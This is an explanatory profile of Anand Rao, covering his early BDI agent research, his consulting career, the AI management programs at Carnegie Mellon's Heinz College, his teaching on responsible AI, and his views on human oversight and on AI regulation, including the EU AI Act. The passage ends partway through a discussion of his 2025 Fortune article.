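# Anand Rao at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College: teaching and commentary on AI policy

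## Who is Anand Rao, and what does he do at Carnegie Mellon?

Anand Rao is a computer scientist and former management consultant who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University. He led global work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the consulting and accounting firm PwC until 2023, when he moved to the university's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. There he teaches graduate students and executives how organisations can use AI, and he comments in the press on how governments should regulate it. A different Anand Rao, a professor of communication in Virginia, published the book *AI Pluralism* in February 2026, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Rao Publishes New Book on AI Pluralism* (2026).

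Two terms recur in Rao's work. *Responsible AI* is the practice of building and using AI so that it is safe, secure, fair, transparent and explainable. *Operationalizing AI* means taking an AI model from experiment to daily use in an organisation, which includes deploying it, scaling it up and monitoring it afterwards. Suppose a bank has built a model for judging loan applications. To operationalize it, the bank has to connect it to its records, train staff to use it and watch for errors as the mix of applicants changes. Responsible AI includes checking that the model treats different groups of applicants fairly and that the bank can explain a refusal. These definitions follow Rao's wording in a 2024 Higher Education Digest interview, *Dr Anand Rao, Distinguished Service Professor of Applied Data Science*, though he was listing what students need to learn, not giving formal definitions.

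### From software agents to consulting

Rao earned a master's degree in computer science from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India in 1984 and a doctorate in AI from the University of Sydney in 1988, according to ExpertFile's *Anand Rao*, a profile that Carnegie Mellon manages. He later became chief research scientist at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, where he worked on software agents, programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on it to reach a goal. Agents then ran on explicit rules and plans, whereas most today run on language models.

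Rao and his colleague Michael Georgeff developed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design for such agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the design with the example of air traffic control. The beliefs of a program that schedules landings are its record of the wind, the runways and the aircraft, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another a minute later and making the most of the runway. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. These mental terms are used loosely, and a "belief" can be as simple as a database entry.

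The program needs the third component, intention, because its time is limited. If it worked out the best plan afresh at every step, it would use up time it needed for acting, and the wind might shift again before it finished. If it never reconsidered, it would continue with a plan that no longer made sense. A stored intention lets the program keep to its plan and reconsider only when something significant has changed. Rao and Georgeff distinguished agents by how readily they give up a plan. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an "open-minded" agent also does so when its desires change. At the time, OASIS, an air-traffic system they had built on the BDI design, was on trial at Sydney airport.

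In 2007 the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems gave its Influential Paper Award to Rao and Georgeff for an earlier BDI paper, from 1991. Rao's official biographies call it the "Most Influential Paper Award for the Decade", a slightly grander name than the foundation uses. The foundation honoured three papers that year, one of them from 1985. The award is still good evidence that other researchers in the field found the design useful, since it recognises work with a lasting effect.

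Rao then took an MBA at Melbourne Business School in 1997, went into consulting and later moved to the United States. By the time he left consulting, he had spent more than 20 years as a partner at PwC and a predecessor firm, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Getting Beyond The Hype On AI* (2023), the page for a webinar in which he spoke. At PwC he was global AI leader, a partner in the data, analytics and AI practice, and head of AI innovation in a products and technology segment. His team advised executives and built AI systems for them in finance, healthcare, retail, defence and several other industries, and he did a good deal of work for insurers. He also drew on some of his older research. He told Higher Education Digest that he had helped companies choose a strategy using agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals each follow their own rules and the analyst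 watches what they produce together.

According to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, Anand Rao has had a 35-year career in consulting, industry and academia. That figure covers all his work in AI and data. In the 2024 interview, Rao dated his interest in the societal impact of AI to "the past decade", or since roughly 2014, when he was already a senior consultant. He said this later work involved helping several governments with their national AI strategies and helping companies with AI risks and responsible AI. He has therefore spent much longer building AI and selling it to businesses than working on policy, and his policy work grew out of consulting.

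### Heinz College and its AI programs

Heinz College is a professional graduate college with two schools, one for information systems and management and one for public policy and management. Rao is also on the faculty of the Block Center for Technology and Society, a Carnegie Mellon research center that studies how new technologies change work and society. He told Higher Education Digest that the center lets him work with researchers across campus on problems that corporate clients bring.

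Rao joined Carnegie Mellon in 2023. In the 2024 interview he said he held the PwC post "until last year", and Insurance Thought Leadership introduced him as a Heinz professor for its webinar of November 29, 2023. His title is Distinguished Service Professor of Applied Data Science and AI. In July 2026 his faculty profile also listed him as "Program Head" without naming the program. The most likely candidate is the master's degree he helped launch.

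Carnegie Mellon announced its Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence Systems Management (AIM) on October 21, 2024, with Rao as faculty co-chair (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024). The degree trains people to choose, install and govern AI systems inside organisations. Rao said it teaches critical thinking, technical skills and management skills. The technical skills include redesigning work processes, preparing data and tuning models.

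Carnegie Mellon University's *Heinz College Announces New Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence Systems Management* lists ten jobs for which the degree prepares students. Seven involve building, running or advising on AI systems: engineer, product owner, systems analyst, strategy consultant, security specialist, expert in generative AI, and senior analyst of AI and data management. The other three (ethicist, governance specialist, and trust and safety officer) would mainly check the work of the first seven. Training both groups in one degree fits Rao's pairing of operationalizing AI with responsible AI.

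Students also work for outside clients, and the college gave six examples of problems they might work on: moderating content on social media, building secure language models with open-source tools, sorting footage of Major League Baseball games, protecting infrastructure "from power grids to voter rolls", automating truck and shipping fleets, and analysing medical images for early signs of disease. The baseball project is mostly an engineering exercise, but others would soon raise hard questions about responsibility, because a moderation system removes some posts by mistake and a model that reads scans will miss disease in some patients.

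All of this describes what the college planned. *Director for AI Systems Management Programs*, a Carnegie Mellon University job advertisement, confirms that the first classes began in fall 2025. But neither the announcement nor the advertisement gives figures for enrolment, completed client projects or graduates' jobs, so there is little basis yet for judging how well the degree works. According to the advertisement, the college also offers a related online certificate and a concentration in AI management for master's students. The new director would coordinate teaching arrangements, student support and growth across all three programs, which suggests that Rao's role is more academic leadership than administration.

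The online certificate, Managing AI Systems, is for people who already have careers. Heinz launched it in October 2024 after government, non-profit and industry partners said they lacked what Jackie Speedy, an associate dean, called "translators", people who understand what AI can do and how to introduce it responsibly. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches Two New Online Graduate Certificates in AI* describes a 12-month program, taught entirely online with live evening classes. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and normally at least five years' experience as a manager, policymaker or non-profit leader, but they do not need a technical background.

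Its three courses follow the two terms defined above fairly closely. In May 2026 Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing AI Systems* listed them as Operationalizing AI Systems, Responsible AI, and Building the AI Organization. The first covers the life of an AI system: which business problems suit AI, whether to build or buy, what data problems to expect, and how to keep a system going once it works. The second covers tests for accuracy, fairness and bias, and what to do and say after an AI system has caused harm. Students finish it by writing a governance plan for an industry case. The third covers strategy, hiring and how to rank competing AI projects, and ends with a plan for introducing AI across an organisation.

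By November 2026 the university had renamed the courses Leading AI Implementation, Responsible AI Governance, and Scaling AI Organizations, but kept their descriptions. The price before any scholarship for the three terms from fall 2026 to summer 2027 had risen by nearly a third, from $16,968 to $22,320. Rao was one of two named faculty members, alongside Karl Maschino, a professor of public policy and management. The May list had also included Rachel Dzombak. The November version of Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing AI Systems* does not list who teaches each course, so Rao's share of the teaching is unclear.

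He also teaches senior leaders in executive education programs. He told Higher Education Digest that he enjoys turning academic ideas into something these leaders can apply, and simplifying AI for graduate students through case studies, debates and games. He also spoke of helping to build a discipline of "AI engineering" over the next five years. His research interests are broader than his courses and include the return that companies get on AI spending, human decision-making, and the links between AI, modern science and Advaita, a school of Indian philosophy that holds the self and ultimate reality to be one.

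### Affiliations and commercial roles

Rao writes and speaks about AI policy as a professor, most fully in a 2025 *Fortune* article on US federal policy. He also has ties to international policy bodies and to companies that make money from AI, and both are relevant to judging his commentary.

On the policy side, Carnegie Mellon University lists five affiliations:

- the Network of Experts on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries
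- the OECD's AI Compute initiative, on the computing power that AI requires
- the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council
- Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI
- the International Congress for the Governance of AI

The list has no dates, and some of these memberships may have lapsed. The World Economic Forum's *Anand S. Rao* doesn't settle this, because it is a biography from his consulting days that still lists him as PwC's global AI leader and omits the council. It is safe to say that Rao has taken part in international discussions of AI policy, in some cases perhaps only while he was at PwC.

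In February 2024 Roots Automation (2024), a New York company that sells AI systems to insurers, appointed Rao to its board as an independent director. Whether he still serves is unconfirmed. Later that year he told Higher Education Digest that he was a venture partner at Golden Sparrow, a fund that invests in young Indian companies, and that he mentored founders of AI companies in India. In a non-profit role, he also chaired the advisory council of a centre for data science and social impact at the Indian School of Development Management.

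The Golden Sparrow role seems to have continued at least until the end of 2025. The firm's *Q4, 2025 Newsletter* credits its overall AI strategy to "Anand", with no surname, which fits Rao's description of his work. The fund's founder wrote there that he had given the team a third of the carry, the fund managers' share of investment profits, but did not say who received how much, so Rao may or may not have a personal stake. The *Q1, 2026 Newsletter* (2026) counts five venture partners but names none of them.

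Ten of the fund's 18 companies work on AI infrastructure or applications. If Rao does share in its profits, he gains when AI companies grow, and regulation that slowed them down could cost him money. But one of the fund's 2025 investments was in security for AI agents, and stricter rules might well help sell that product.

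## What does Rao teach about using AI responsibly?

Rao mainly teaches operationalizing AI and responsible AI, the subjects of two of the online certificate's three courses. His Carnegie Mellon University profile lists both among his areas of expertise, along with language models and agent-based modelling, which it does not list as courses he teaches.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* is the fullest public outline of the two subjects. It is a set of four open courses from Heinz College for people who will work with open-source AI in the public sector. The outline doesn't name its writers, so it is better evidence of how the college approaches these subjects than of what Rao does in class.

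The course on operationalizing AI is fairly technical. Students learn project management and cost-benefit analysis, but also the standard tools for keeping a model running. The bank's loan model from earlier shows where the tools fit. A data scientist builds the model in JupyterLab, an interactive workspace for writing and testing code. Docker bundles the finished model with the software it needs, so it runs the same way on the bank's servers as on a laptop. Kubernetes runs copies of that bundle across many machines and restarts any that fail. Kubeflow automates the steps of retraining, and Kafka carries new applications to the model as they arrive. Evidently compares those applications with the training data. If the share of self-employed applicants jumps, for example, it warns the bank that the model is now scoring many applicants of a kind that was rare in that data. Managers taking the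 certificate do a less technical project, explaining how they would manage AI in a hypothetical company.

Students in the responsible AI course learn to carry out impact assessments and audits. They also study the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The course's fairness tests are harder than they sound because fairness has several definitions, and a model often can't meet them all. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 50, so the groups would have very different approval rates. To approve 65 from each group, the bank would have to turn down 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more for loans, because no test can settle that.

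Rao's own definition leaves room for this choice. Siwicki, in *How to apply responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an interview for the trade publication Healthcare IT News, quotes him as asking for AI that is fair on "one or more dimensions of fairness". Rao described responsible AI there as three successive levels:

1. Safe and secure AI "does no harm". It doesn't hurt people physically or emotionally, it is factual where it needs to be, and it withstands attacks.
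2. Trustworthy AI "does good". People can interpret and explain its results, and someone is accountable for it.
3. Beneficial AI "does good for all". Its builders have looked for bias and made it fair in at least one sense.

The order of Rao's levels is debatable. A model that misses cancer more often in one group of patients harms those patients, so it fails at the lowest level, but Rao deals with bias only at the highest. A hospital that followed the levels in order might leave its bias tests until last, so the scheme is safer as a checklist.

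### Case studies, debates and games

Rao told Higher Education Digest that he teaches AI ethics with real and invented case studies that each combine several harms, and that students look at ways to reduce them. A class might consider a hospital chatbot that leaks patients' records and also gives worse advice to people who write in Spanish. Combining the harms helps students see that a remedy for one can worsen another, which they could easily miss if they studied each separately. To find out which patients get worse advice, the hospital needs to collect more personal data about them, so a leak could expose more.

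Rao uses debates on hard ethical questions to expose students to other points of view and to trade-offs. He also designs games about the effects of AI on society and encourages students to design their own. The three he named are "AI Futures – The Workforce Odyssey", "AI Governance Game" and "AI Bias Game". Their rules don't seem to be public. Designing a game may well teach more than playing one. A student who writes a governance game has to weigh harm against speed by deciding how many points a company gains for releasing a product early and how many it loses when the product hurts someone.

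Rao said he also uses generative AI to create teaching material, including games with several AI agents and what he calls "Socratic books". The Carnegie Mellon University curriculum encourages other teachers to do something similar and includes sample prompts for a language model. One is for a 20–30 minute activity on interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its results) for 20 graduate students in small groups.

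Rao gave no results from his own classes in the interview, and research on comparable games offers only suggestive evidence that this kind of teaching works. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which participants explore possible AI futures. Recurring patterns over four years of play included the destabilising effect of AI races and the difficulty of reconciling companies' interests with those of nations. The researchers believe the game effectively exposed participants to the complexity of governing AI. They may be right, but their view rests largely on facilitators' impressions, and players can recognise that a problem is complex without getting better at handling it.

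A direct test is feasible. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Li designed a game in which the player is a journalist investigating discrimination in hiring, and assessed 42 university students before and after they played. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the game's effect from the effect of spending time thinking about bias. A stronger test of Rao's methods would be to give half a class the AI Bias Game and the other half an ordinary reading on the same subject, then question both groups some weeks later.

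### Returns on AI spending

Rao described three misconceptions he often meets in his work. One is that advances in AI, especially generative AI, will automatically bring companies a better return on investment, and that economic growth and benefits for society will follow. Rao responds that AI can do harm if nobody checks it. He argues that social policy and regulation have to steer it towards augmentation, which means using AI to support people's decisions rather than to replace people.

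This addresses the claim about society better than the claim about companies, because a company can avoid every harm and still lose money on AI. Rao's comments to InformationWeek are more useful on companies. According to his Carnegie Mellon University profile, he said the three biggest challenges for businesses are measuring returns, realising them and maintaining them.

A made-up example shows how much the first two can matter. A company pays $200,000 a year for an AI tool, and 100 employees each save two hours a week. At $50 an hour over 48 weeks, the time saved is worth $480,000, a 140% return after subtracting the cost. But employees spend some of that time correcting what the AI produced. IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms* (2026) cites a survey of 3,200 leaders and employees in the tech sector, in which rework took up around 37% of the time saved. At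 that rate, the saving falls to about $302,000 and the return to 51%. If employees then use only half of the remaining hours productively, the company gets back about $151,000 and loses nearly a quarter of what it spent.

Surveys of executives show a similar gap between productivity and financial gains. CFO Brew's *To measure the ROI of AI, take workslop into account* (2026) compares two. In an EY survey of 500 business leaders in December 2025, 96% of organisations had seen productivity gains from AI. Yet more than half of the 4,454 chief executives surveyed that fall by PwC, Rao's former employer, said AI had neither lowered their costs nor raised their revenue. Both results can be true, since a company can become more productive without yet earning or saving anything from it, though CFO Brew treats them as conflicting. Deloitte's figures, in Fortune's *Hidden ROI of AI* (2026), show the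 same gap: 66% of respondents reported better efficiency and productivity, but only 20% of organisations were increasing revenue through AI, while 74% hoped to.

These are executives' own estimates, and all three firms sell advice on AI. Still, the estimates support Rao's claim that returns aren't automatic, though they don't show that returns are absent or that companies are losing interest. In the Deloitte figures, the share of leaders who said AI was having a transformative effect rose from 12% to 25% in a year, and 84% were increasing their AI budgets.

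Maintaining a return is difficult for a different reason. Rao told the magazine CIO that companies struggle to put generative AI into daily use because the models keep changing, as do the tools around them, such as vector databases, which find stored text by its meaning. Companies need stability, he said: "Tell me what to do for the next three months". This is sensible, but a company that freezes its tools also gives up any improvements released in the meantime. It can manage this trade-off by testing every new model on a fixed set of its own past cases and switching only when the results justify the disruption.

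### Trust

Rao says another misconception is that people will trust and adopt an AI system once its builders have made it trustworthy. He says people need to see over time that a system is reliable, transparent and fair before they trust it, and that the organisation using it has to manage that trust actively. He attributed this to his own research but didn't name a study in the interview.

The reasoning is sound. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, but trust is an attitude of the person using it, who may trust the system too little or too much. A doctor who has seen a diagnostic model make one glaring error may ignore it for months, even if it is usually right. Another doctor may see it do so well on common illnesses that she stops checking its answers on rare ones, where it is much weaker. In the interview Rao was mainly concerned with people who trust good systems too little, but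 trusting a system too much can be more dangerous. An organisation that tried only to increase trust would make that problem worse. It should aim for trust that matches the system's record on each kind of task.

Rao also said that the relationship depends on both the human and the AI and can change over time. For example, a software update might improve the diagnostic model's average performance but make it worse on a few conditions for which doctors have learned to rely on it. Their trust would then be out of date. Managing trust here would mean telling them what had changed and publishing error rates by condition, since a single overall score would hide the problem.

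### Oversight, in hospitals and elsewhere

The remaining misconception Rao identifies is that AI can operate without much human oversight. In 2024 he said this view overestimated what AI could do at the time, and that AI needs continuing human guidance to stay in line with ethical standards and business goals.

The point about ability is now dated. By late 2026, AI agents could work through many long tasks without step-by-step guidance. Some people in the industry now want agents to check the work too. One of them, Kulkarni, quoted in IT Brew, sees rework as a bottleneck that agents will eventually overcome by reviewing one another's work.

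Having one agent check another could catch many mistakes, but how many depends on whether the agents make the same ones. If the first agent gets 5% of cases wrong and the second catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.5% of cases go out wrong. But suppose the two run on similar models, and half of the first agent's errors come from a blind spot they share. If the second agent catches none of those and nine in ten of the rest, 2.75% of cases go out wrong, more than five times as many. Human reviewers and agents built on quite different models are useful partly because they are likely to have different blind spots.

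Human oversight also has limits. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct answers in a row may barely read the next one, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can make its results worse by overruling it. It therefore makes sense to ask how much oversight a task needs, and *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) has a chapter on the optimal amount. An agent that sorts internal documents could probably run with occasional spot checks, because its mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. An agent that refuses loans needs closer supervision even if it makes fewer mistakes.

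Rao's point about guidance has held up better, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. A very capable agent can carry out a bad instruction well, and somebody still has to choose its goals and take responsibility for the results. Researchers at MIT have reached a similar view about how to design agents. According to LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity*, they favour collaboration, with workers trained to use AI as an assistant and not to regard it as all-knowing.

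Rao is strictest about health care. He told Siwicki that AI should mainly augment human decisions there and that most, if not all, systems should have a "human in the loop". He didn't say whether he meant a doctor who approves every result before anyone acts on it or one who reviews a sample afterwards. A later review can prevent future errors, but only approval in advance can stop an error before it reaches a patient.

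He also said that hospitals should comply with privacy law and test, evaluate, verify and validate a system before they use it widely. Verifying usually means checking that the system meets its specification, and validating means checking that it does its job where people will use it. A model for reading scans could pass the first check and fail the second if the hospital's scanners produced different images from those the developer used. He wanted more extensive oversight and rigorous testing in different contexts for generative AI, which can give wrong answers in a confident tone.

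None of this protects people who consult a chatbot at home. Rao warned of "disastrous consequences" for patients who act on AI medical advice without checking with a clinician, because it is hard to tell when the advice is wrong. He proposed educating the public and caregivers about the risks. That should help people who have a doctor to ask, but it does much less for those who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.

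## When does Rao think governments should regulate AI?

Rao thinks governments will eventually have to regulate AI, but that they can hold back where companies have good reasons to regulate themselves. He explained this by email for the InformationWeek article *Should Government Be Allowed to Regulate AI?* (Edwards, 2024), which also quotes a lawyer and another academic. The article includes only a few sentences from Rao, so this account of his view depends heavily on his exact wording.

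Rao begins by comparing AI without government oversight to a car speeding down the road "without brakes or a steering wheel". A ban acts as a brake by keeping a dangerous product off the market. Rao also wants governments to do some steering, by directing AI "toward societal benefit". Steering is harder, because a government has to know which uses of AI are worth encouraging as well as which ones hurt people.

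The comparison is weaker than it looks. Carmakers would fit brakes even without a law, because nobody would buy a car that couldn't stop. Regulation matters more for people who never chose the car, such as pedestrians and anyone who breathes its exhaust.

Rao then says that unregulated AI could amplify existing biases, injure people physically and psychologically, and erode public trust in technology. Unlike the other harms, the loss of trust also hurts careful companies. Someone who has had bad advice from one chatbot may refuse to try a better one, so a company with a good product has its own reason to want rules for its competitors.

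Rao also thinks the rules should neither hold back technology nor worsen economic inequality. Safety and innovation don't always conflict. Hoda Heidari, who co-leads Carnegie Mellon University's responsible AI initiative, argues in the university's *AI is here to stay. How Do We Govern It?* that principles such as fairness and transparency often lead to better products.

Rao doesn't say whether he means inequality between people, countries or companies. If he means companies, a government that regulated AI because a few of them were too powerful could make them more powerful, since compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small firms. A rule that cost every AI developer $200,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $2 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. Digital Regulation Platform's *Transformative technologies (AI)* warns that heavy compliance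 costs could leave a market in which only large firms can afford to comply.

### Substantial risk and a few dominant firms

Rao says companies have ample incentives for self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules without a government mandate. He thinks it is logical for governments to stay out where the market guides companies well. But he advises against a hands-off approach when the risks become substantial "and when just a few entities are vying for dominance", because those companies may put commercial gain ahead of society's values.

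The "and" is ambiguous. Rao could mean that governments should act only when both things are true, or that either one is reason enough. He doesn't say which, and the answer changes what a government should do in two of the four possible situations:

| Situation | Example | If both are required | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk, few firms | The most capable general-purpose models | Regulate | Regulate |
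| Substantial risk, many firms | A small firm's hiring tool | Leave alone | Regulate |
| Small risk, few firms | Music recommendations | Leave alone | Regulate |
| Small risk, many firms | Photo filters | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The most revealing case is a hypothetical company of 20 people that sells software for ranking job applications. It has about 200 competitors, none with more than a few per cent of the market. Its 300 customers each receive 400 applications a year, so the software processes 120,000. Trained on past hiring decisions, it marks down people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers. If it wrongly screens out 3% of applicants, 3,600 people a year lose a chance at a job.

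This market is unlikely to correct itself. The customers are employers, who never meet the good candidates they have missed. The applicants, like the pedestrians, didn't choose the software and may not know it exists. More competition could make things worse. If a proper bias test costs $50,000 a year, or about $167 per customer, a competitor that skips the test can charge less for a product that looks just as good. AI Myths' *We can't regulate AI* argues more generally that regulation sets a minimum standard for all companies, and that without one, competition on price can become a race to the bottom.

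So it would be a mistake to require both conditions, but treating either as enough seems excessive. Governments would then write AI rules for music recommendations because two or three companies supplied most of them. Competition law is better suited to that kind of market concentration. Rao has commented on one such case, the US Justice Department's antitrust trial against Google, in which OpenAI and Perplexity AI argued that Google's dominance in search was holding back AI search tools. In April 2025, Carnegie Mellon University quoted him as doubting that rivals needed all of Google's data. He thought they would be more interested in "the channel and the distribution that Chrome offers", meaning access to the browser's users. A court can deal with that kind of advantage without any law on AI.

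Rao's condition is most defensible if it means that substantial risk is enough to justify regulation and that a concentrated market strengthens the case. Customers of a dominant company have few alternatives if it behaves badly, and companies racing for first place are tempted to release products early. Self-regulation is also less convincing when the three companies that most need oversight write the rules.

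Rao may well have meant this. He told Siwicki that generative AI in health care needs closer oversight because it could do more harm than older AI, and he didn't mention how many companies make it. But he was discussing how hospitals should manage their systems, not what the law should require, so this is only weak evidence.

Even this version leaves "substantial" undefined, and somebody has to measure the risk. In the hiring example, the company and its customers hold the records that would show the 3,600 lost chances. A government that waited for proof of substantial risk might never get it unless it first required companies to test their products and report the results.

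### Objections from a lawyer and a computer scientist

Edwards interviewed the three experts separately, so Rao doesn't answer the other two directly. Some of his remarks bear on their objections anyway.

Rebecca Engrav, who co-chairs the AI practice at the law firm Perkins Coie, would first ask whether an existing law can deal with a concern. She says that laws written for a single technology become "wooden and poorly tuned over time", especially in the United States, where legislators rarely update them. In her view, a new rule makes sense only if there is broad agreement on a type of harm that existing rules can't remedy. The harm should also be substantial and likely to continue, and the new rule must be able to remedy it.

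Engrav's test is easier to apply to the hiring tool than Rao's condition because it doesn't depend on how many companies are in the market. The harm is substantial and would continue, and a compulsory bias test might well reduce it. But US law already forbids sex discrimination in hiring and can apply to practices that look neutral but put women at a disadvantage, so Engrav could reasonably say no new law is necessary.

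Rao doesn't respond to this point in the article. A partial answer is that a law against discrimination does little good if nobody detects the discrimination. Ramayya Krishnan, speaking as dean of Heinz College in Carnegie Mellon University's article, agrees with Engrav that lawmakers shouldn't regulate the technology itself, "because the technology will evolve". He wants existing enforcement agencies to develop the ability to oversee AI. For hiring, that would be the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose staff would need to know how to examine a ranking model. This approach would work well for the hiring tool but less well for harms that no existing agency covers.

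Engrav also thought that too little was known in April 2024 to predict that new rules would reduce risk without unduly burdening business, and that governments should therefore leave AI alone for the time being. Rao has no reply to this either. He may not need one, because Edwards paraphrases him as saying only that regulation would "eventually" be necessary. But waiting is more reasonable for some harms than for others. Hiring bias produces a steady stream of cases that regulators can learn from. Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, lists AI-designed biological weapons among the dangers that concern regulators, and a single case of their use could be a catastrophe. Engrav's preference for regulating harms that recur would lead governments to act too late against such weapons.

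Arthur "Barney" Maccabe, who directs a computing and data institute at the University of Arizona, doubts that governments can write good AI rules, arguing that AI "will always outpace the creation of comprehensive regulation". He prefers self-regulation, with government endorsement where it works, and would also look to professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery for guidance. He sees government regulation as a last resort.

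Rao agrees that self-regulation can work, and his condition describes when it stops being enough. He does not address Maccabe's main objection, which concerns whether legislators can keep up. They seem to differ more about the remedy than about the dangers. The University of Arizona's *Balancing Innovation with Oversight* (2024), which summarizes Maccabe's position, cites bias and the loss of public trust as risks that oversight should prevent, and Rao had named both.

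Maccabe's example, the National Futures Association, supports his argument less than it seems to. The association sets and enforces rules for US firms that trade futures and similar contracts. But most firms that handle such trades for the public have to join it by law, so they can't simply leave and keep trading if they dislike the rules, and a federal agency supervises it. The example shows that an industry can write detailed rules well when the government makes them compulsory. Without that backing, a professional society could publish an excellent standard for hiring software, and the company that skipped its bias test could ignore it.

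### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone much further than Engrav or Maccabe would like. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe it as the first omnibus AI regulation in the world. Its model is European product safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain standards before selling it. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk:

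- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans these uses, which include some kinds of social scoring.
- **High risk:** Providers have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Bird & Bird's *Navigating AI governance across the globe* gives recruitment and health care as examples.
- **Limited risk:** Companies have to be open about their use of AI, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
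- **Minimal risk:** The Act adds almost no duties.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. Their providers must document how they built the model and publish a summary of its training data. According to PwC's *Next Move special edition*, models that pose "systemic risk" face stricter standards, and a European AI Office supervises the providers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

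The heaviest fines, for banned uses, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to PwC's *EU AI Act* (2025). For breaches of the high-risk rules, the limits are €15 million or 3%. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, while small and medium-sized companies face the lower, which partly addresses Rao's concern about inequality. Under the high-risk rules, a hiring-software company with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of up to €60,000, while one with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. The small company would still have to pay for the tests and paperwork.

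The rules take effect in stages. According to TrustArc, the bans took effect on February 2, 2025, the duties for general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025, and most of the remaining rules were originally due on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission gained the power that day to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

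The timing of the high-risk rules is less certain. In 2025 the Commission proposed phasing them in later, by December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and by August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. According to PwC, the proposal would leave the risk tiers unchanged. By May 2026, PwC's *New Deadlines, Same Requirements* was advising German companies on a revised timetable. It is unconfirmed whether the delay became law as proposed, so the hiring-software company may or may not have to comply yet.

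This history gives Maccabe's objection some support. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add the framework for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations could also become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. The high-risk tier should last longer because it depends on what a system is for, an approach close to what Krishnan recommends. AI that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on an older machine-learning model or the latest language model.

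The Act's triggers only partly match Rao's condition. Market share is irrelevant for high-risk uses, so the hiring tool falls under the rules even though 200 competitors sell something similar. This fits the version of his condition in which substantial risk is enough. The rules on systemic risk come closest to his worry about dominance, because the Commission can consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But reach measures how far a fault could spread rather than how few companies are competing, so six rival models could all meet the threshold while a company that dominated a small specialist market might fall below it.

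Rao doesn't seem to have said publicly what he thinks of the EU's AI Act. Edwards mentions the European Parliament's vote for it in March 2024, but none of Rao's quoted remarks refer to it, and Carnegie Mellon lists no press appearance in which he discusses it. His Heinz colleague Rayid Ghani told CIO Dive that the Act would "force companies to be adults" about developing and using AI, but Rao may not share that opinion. Rao's 2025 remark that the matter is "less about regulation" doesn't show his view of the Act either, since he was discussing policy in the United States.

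## What has Rao said about US federal AI policy, and does his argument hold?

Rao's only long statement on US federal policy is an opinion article that *Fortune* published in August 2025. He had already made two brief remarks to reporters, one about a federal agency's use of AI and one about a federal court case.

In April 2024 FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported on AI at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Carnegie Mellon University quotes Rao as saying that it was "still very early days" and that the agency was taking "a conservative, cautious approach". He described the approach without praising or criticizing it. He knew the problem well because he had helped build the air-traffic system that went on trial in Sydney in the 1990s. Caution makes sense where one mistake can kill hundreds of people. The agency was still careful two years later. *How the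 FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) describes a project to ease air traffic controllers' workload, which one participant said wasn't focused on "safety critical functions".

During the Google antitrust trial, Rao also doubted that rivals needed all of Google's data as much as they wanted access to Chrome's users. In September 2025 the judge let Google keep Chrome but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and barred it from making exclusive distribution deals. Liedtke (2025), in *Google faces antitrust déjà vu*, writes that Google deflected the government's attack. If Rao was right about what rivals wanted, the ban on exclusive deals may help them more than the data will.

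Rao doesn't seem to have commented publicly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, or on federal policy in 2026. Biden used an executive order, which is a presidential directive to federal agencies, because Congress couldn't agree on legislation, according to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

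### The orders of July 2025

In his 2025 *Fortune* article, *I've been a thought leader on operationalizing AI for over 35 years*, Rao responds to three orders that Trump signed on July 23, 2025, and to a speech in which Trump promised that America would win the AI race. Rao fears that large tech companies will win the race and still do society catastrophic harm.

Rao introduces himself as having done academic research on responsible AI for over 35 years. This is an overstatement because the figure covers all his work on AI.

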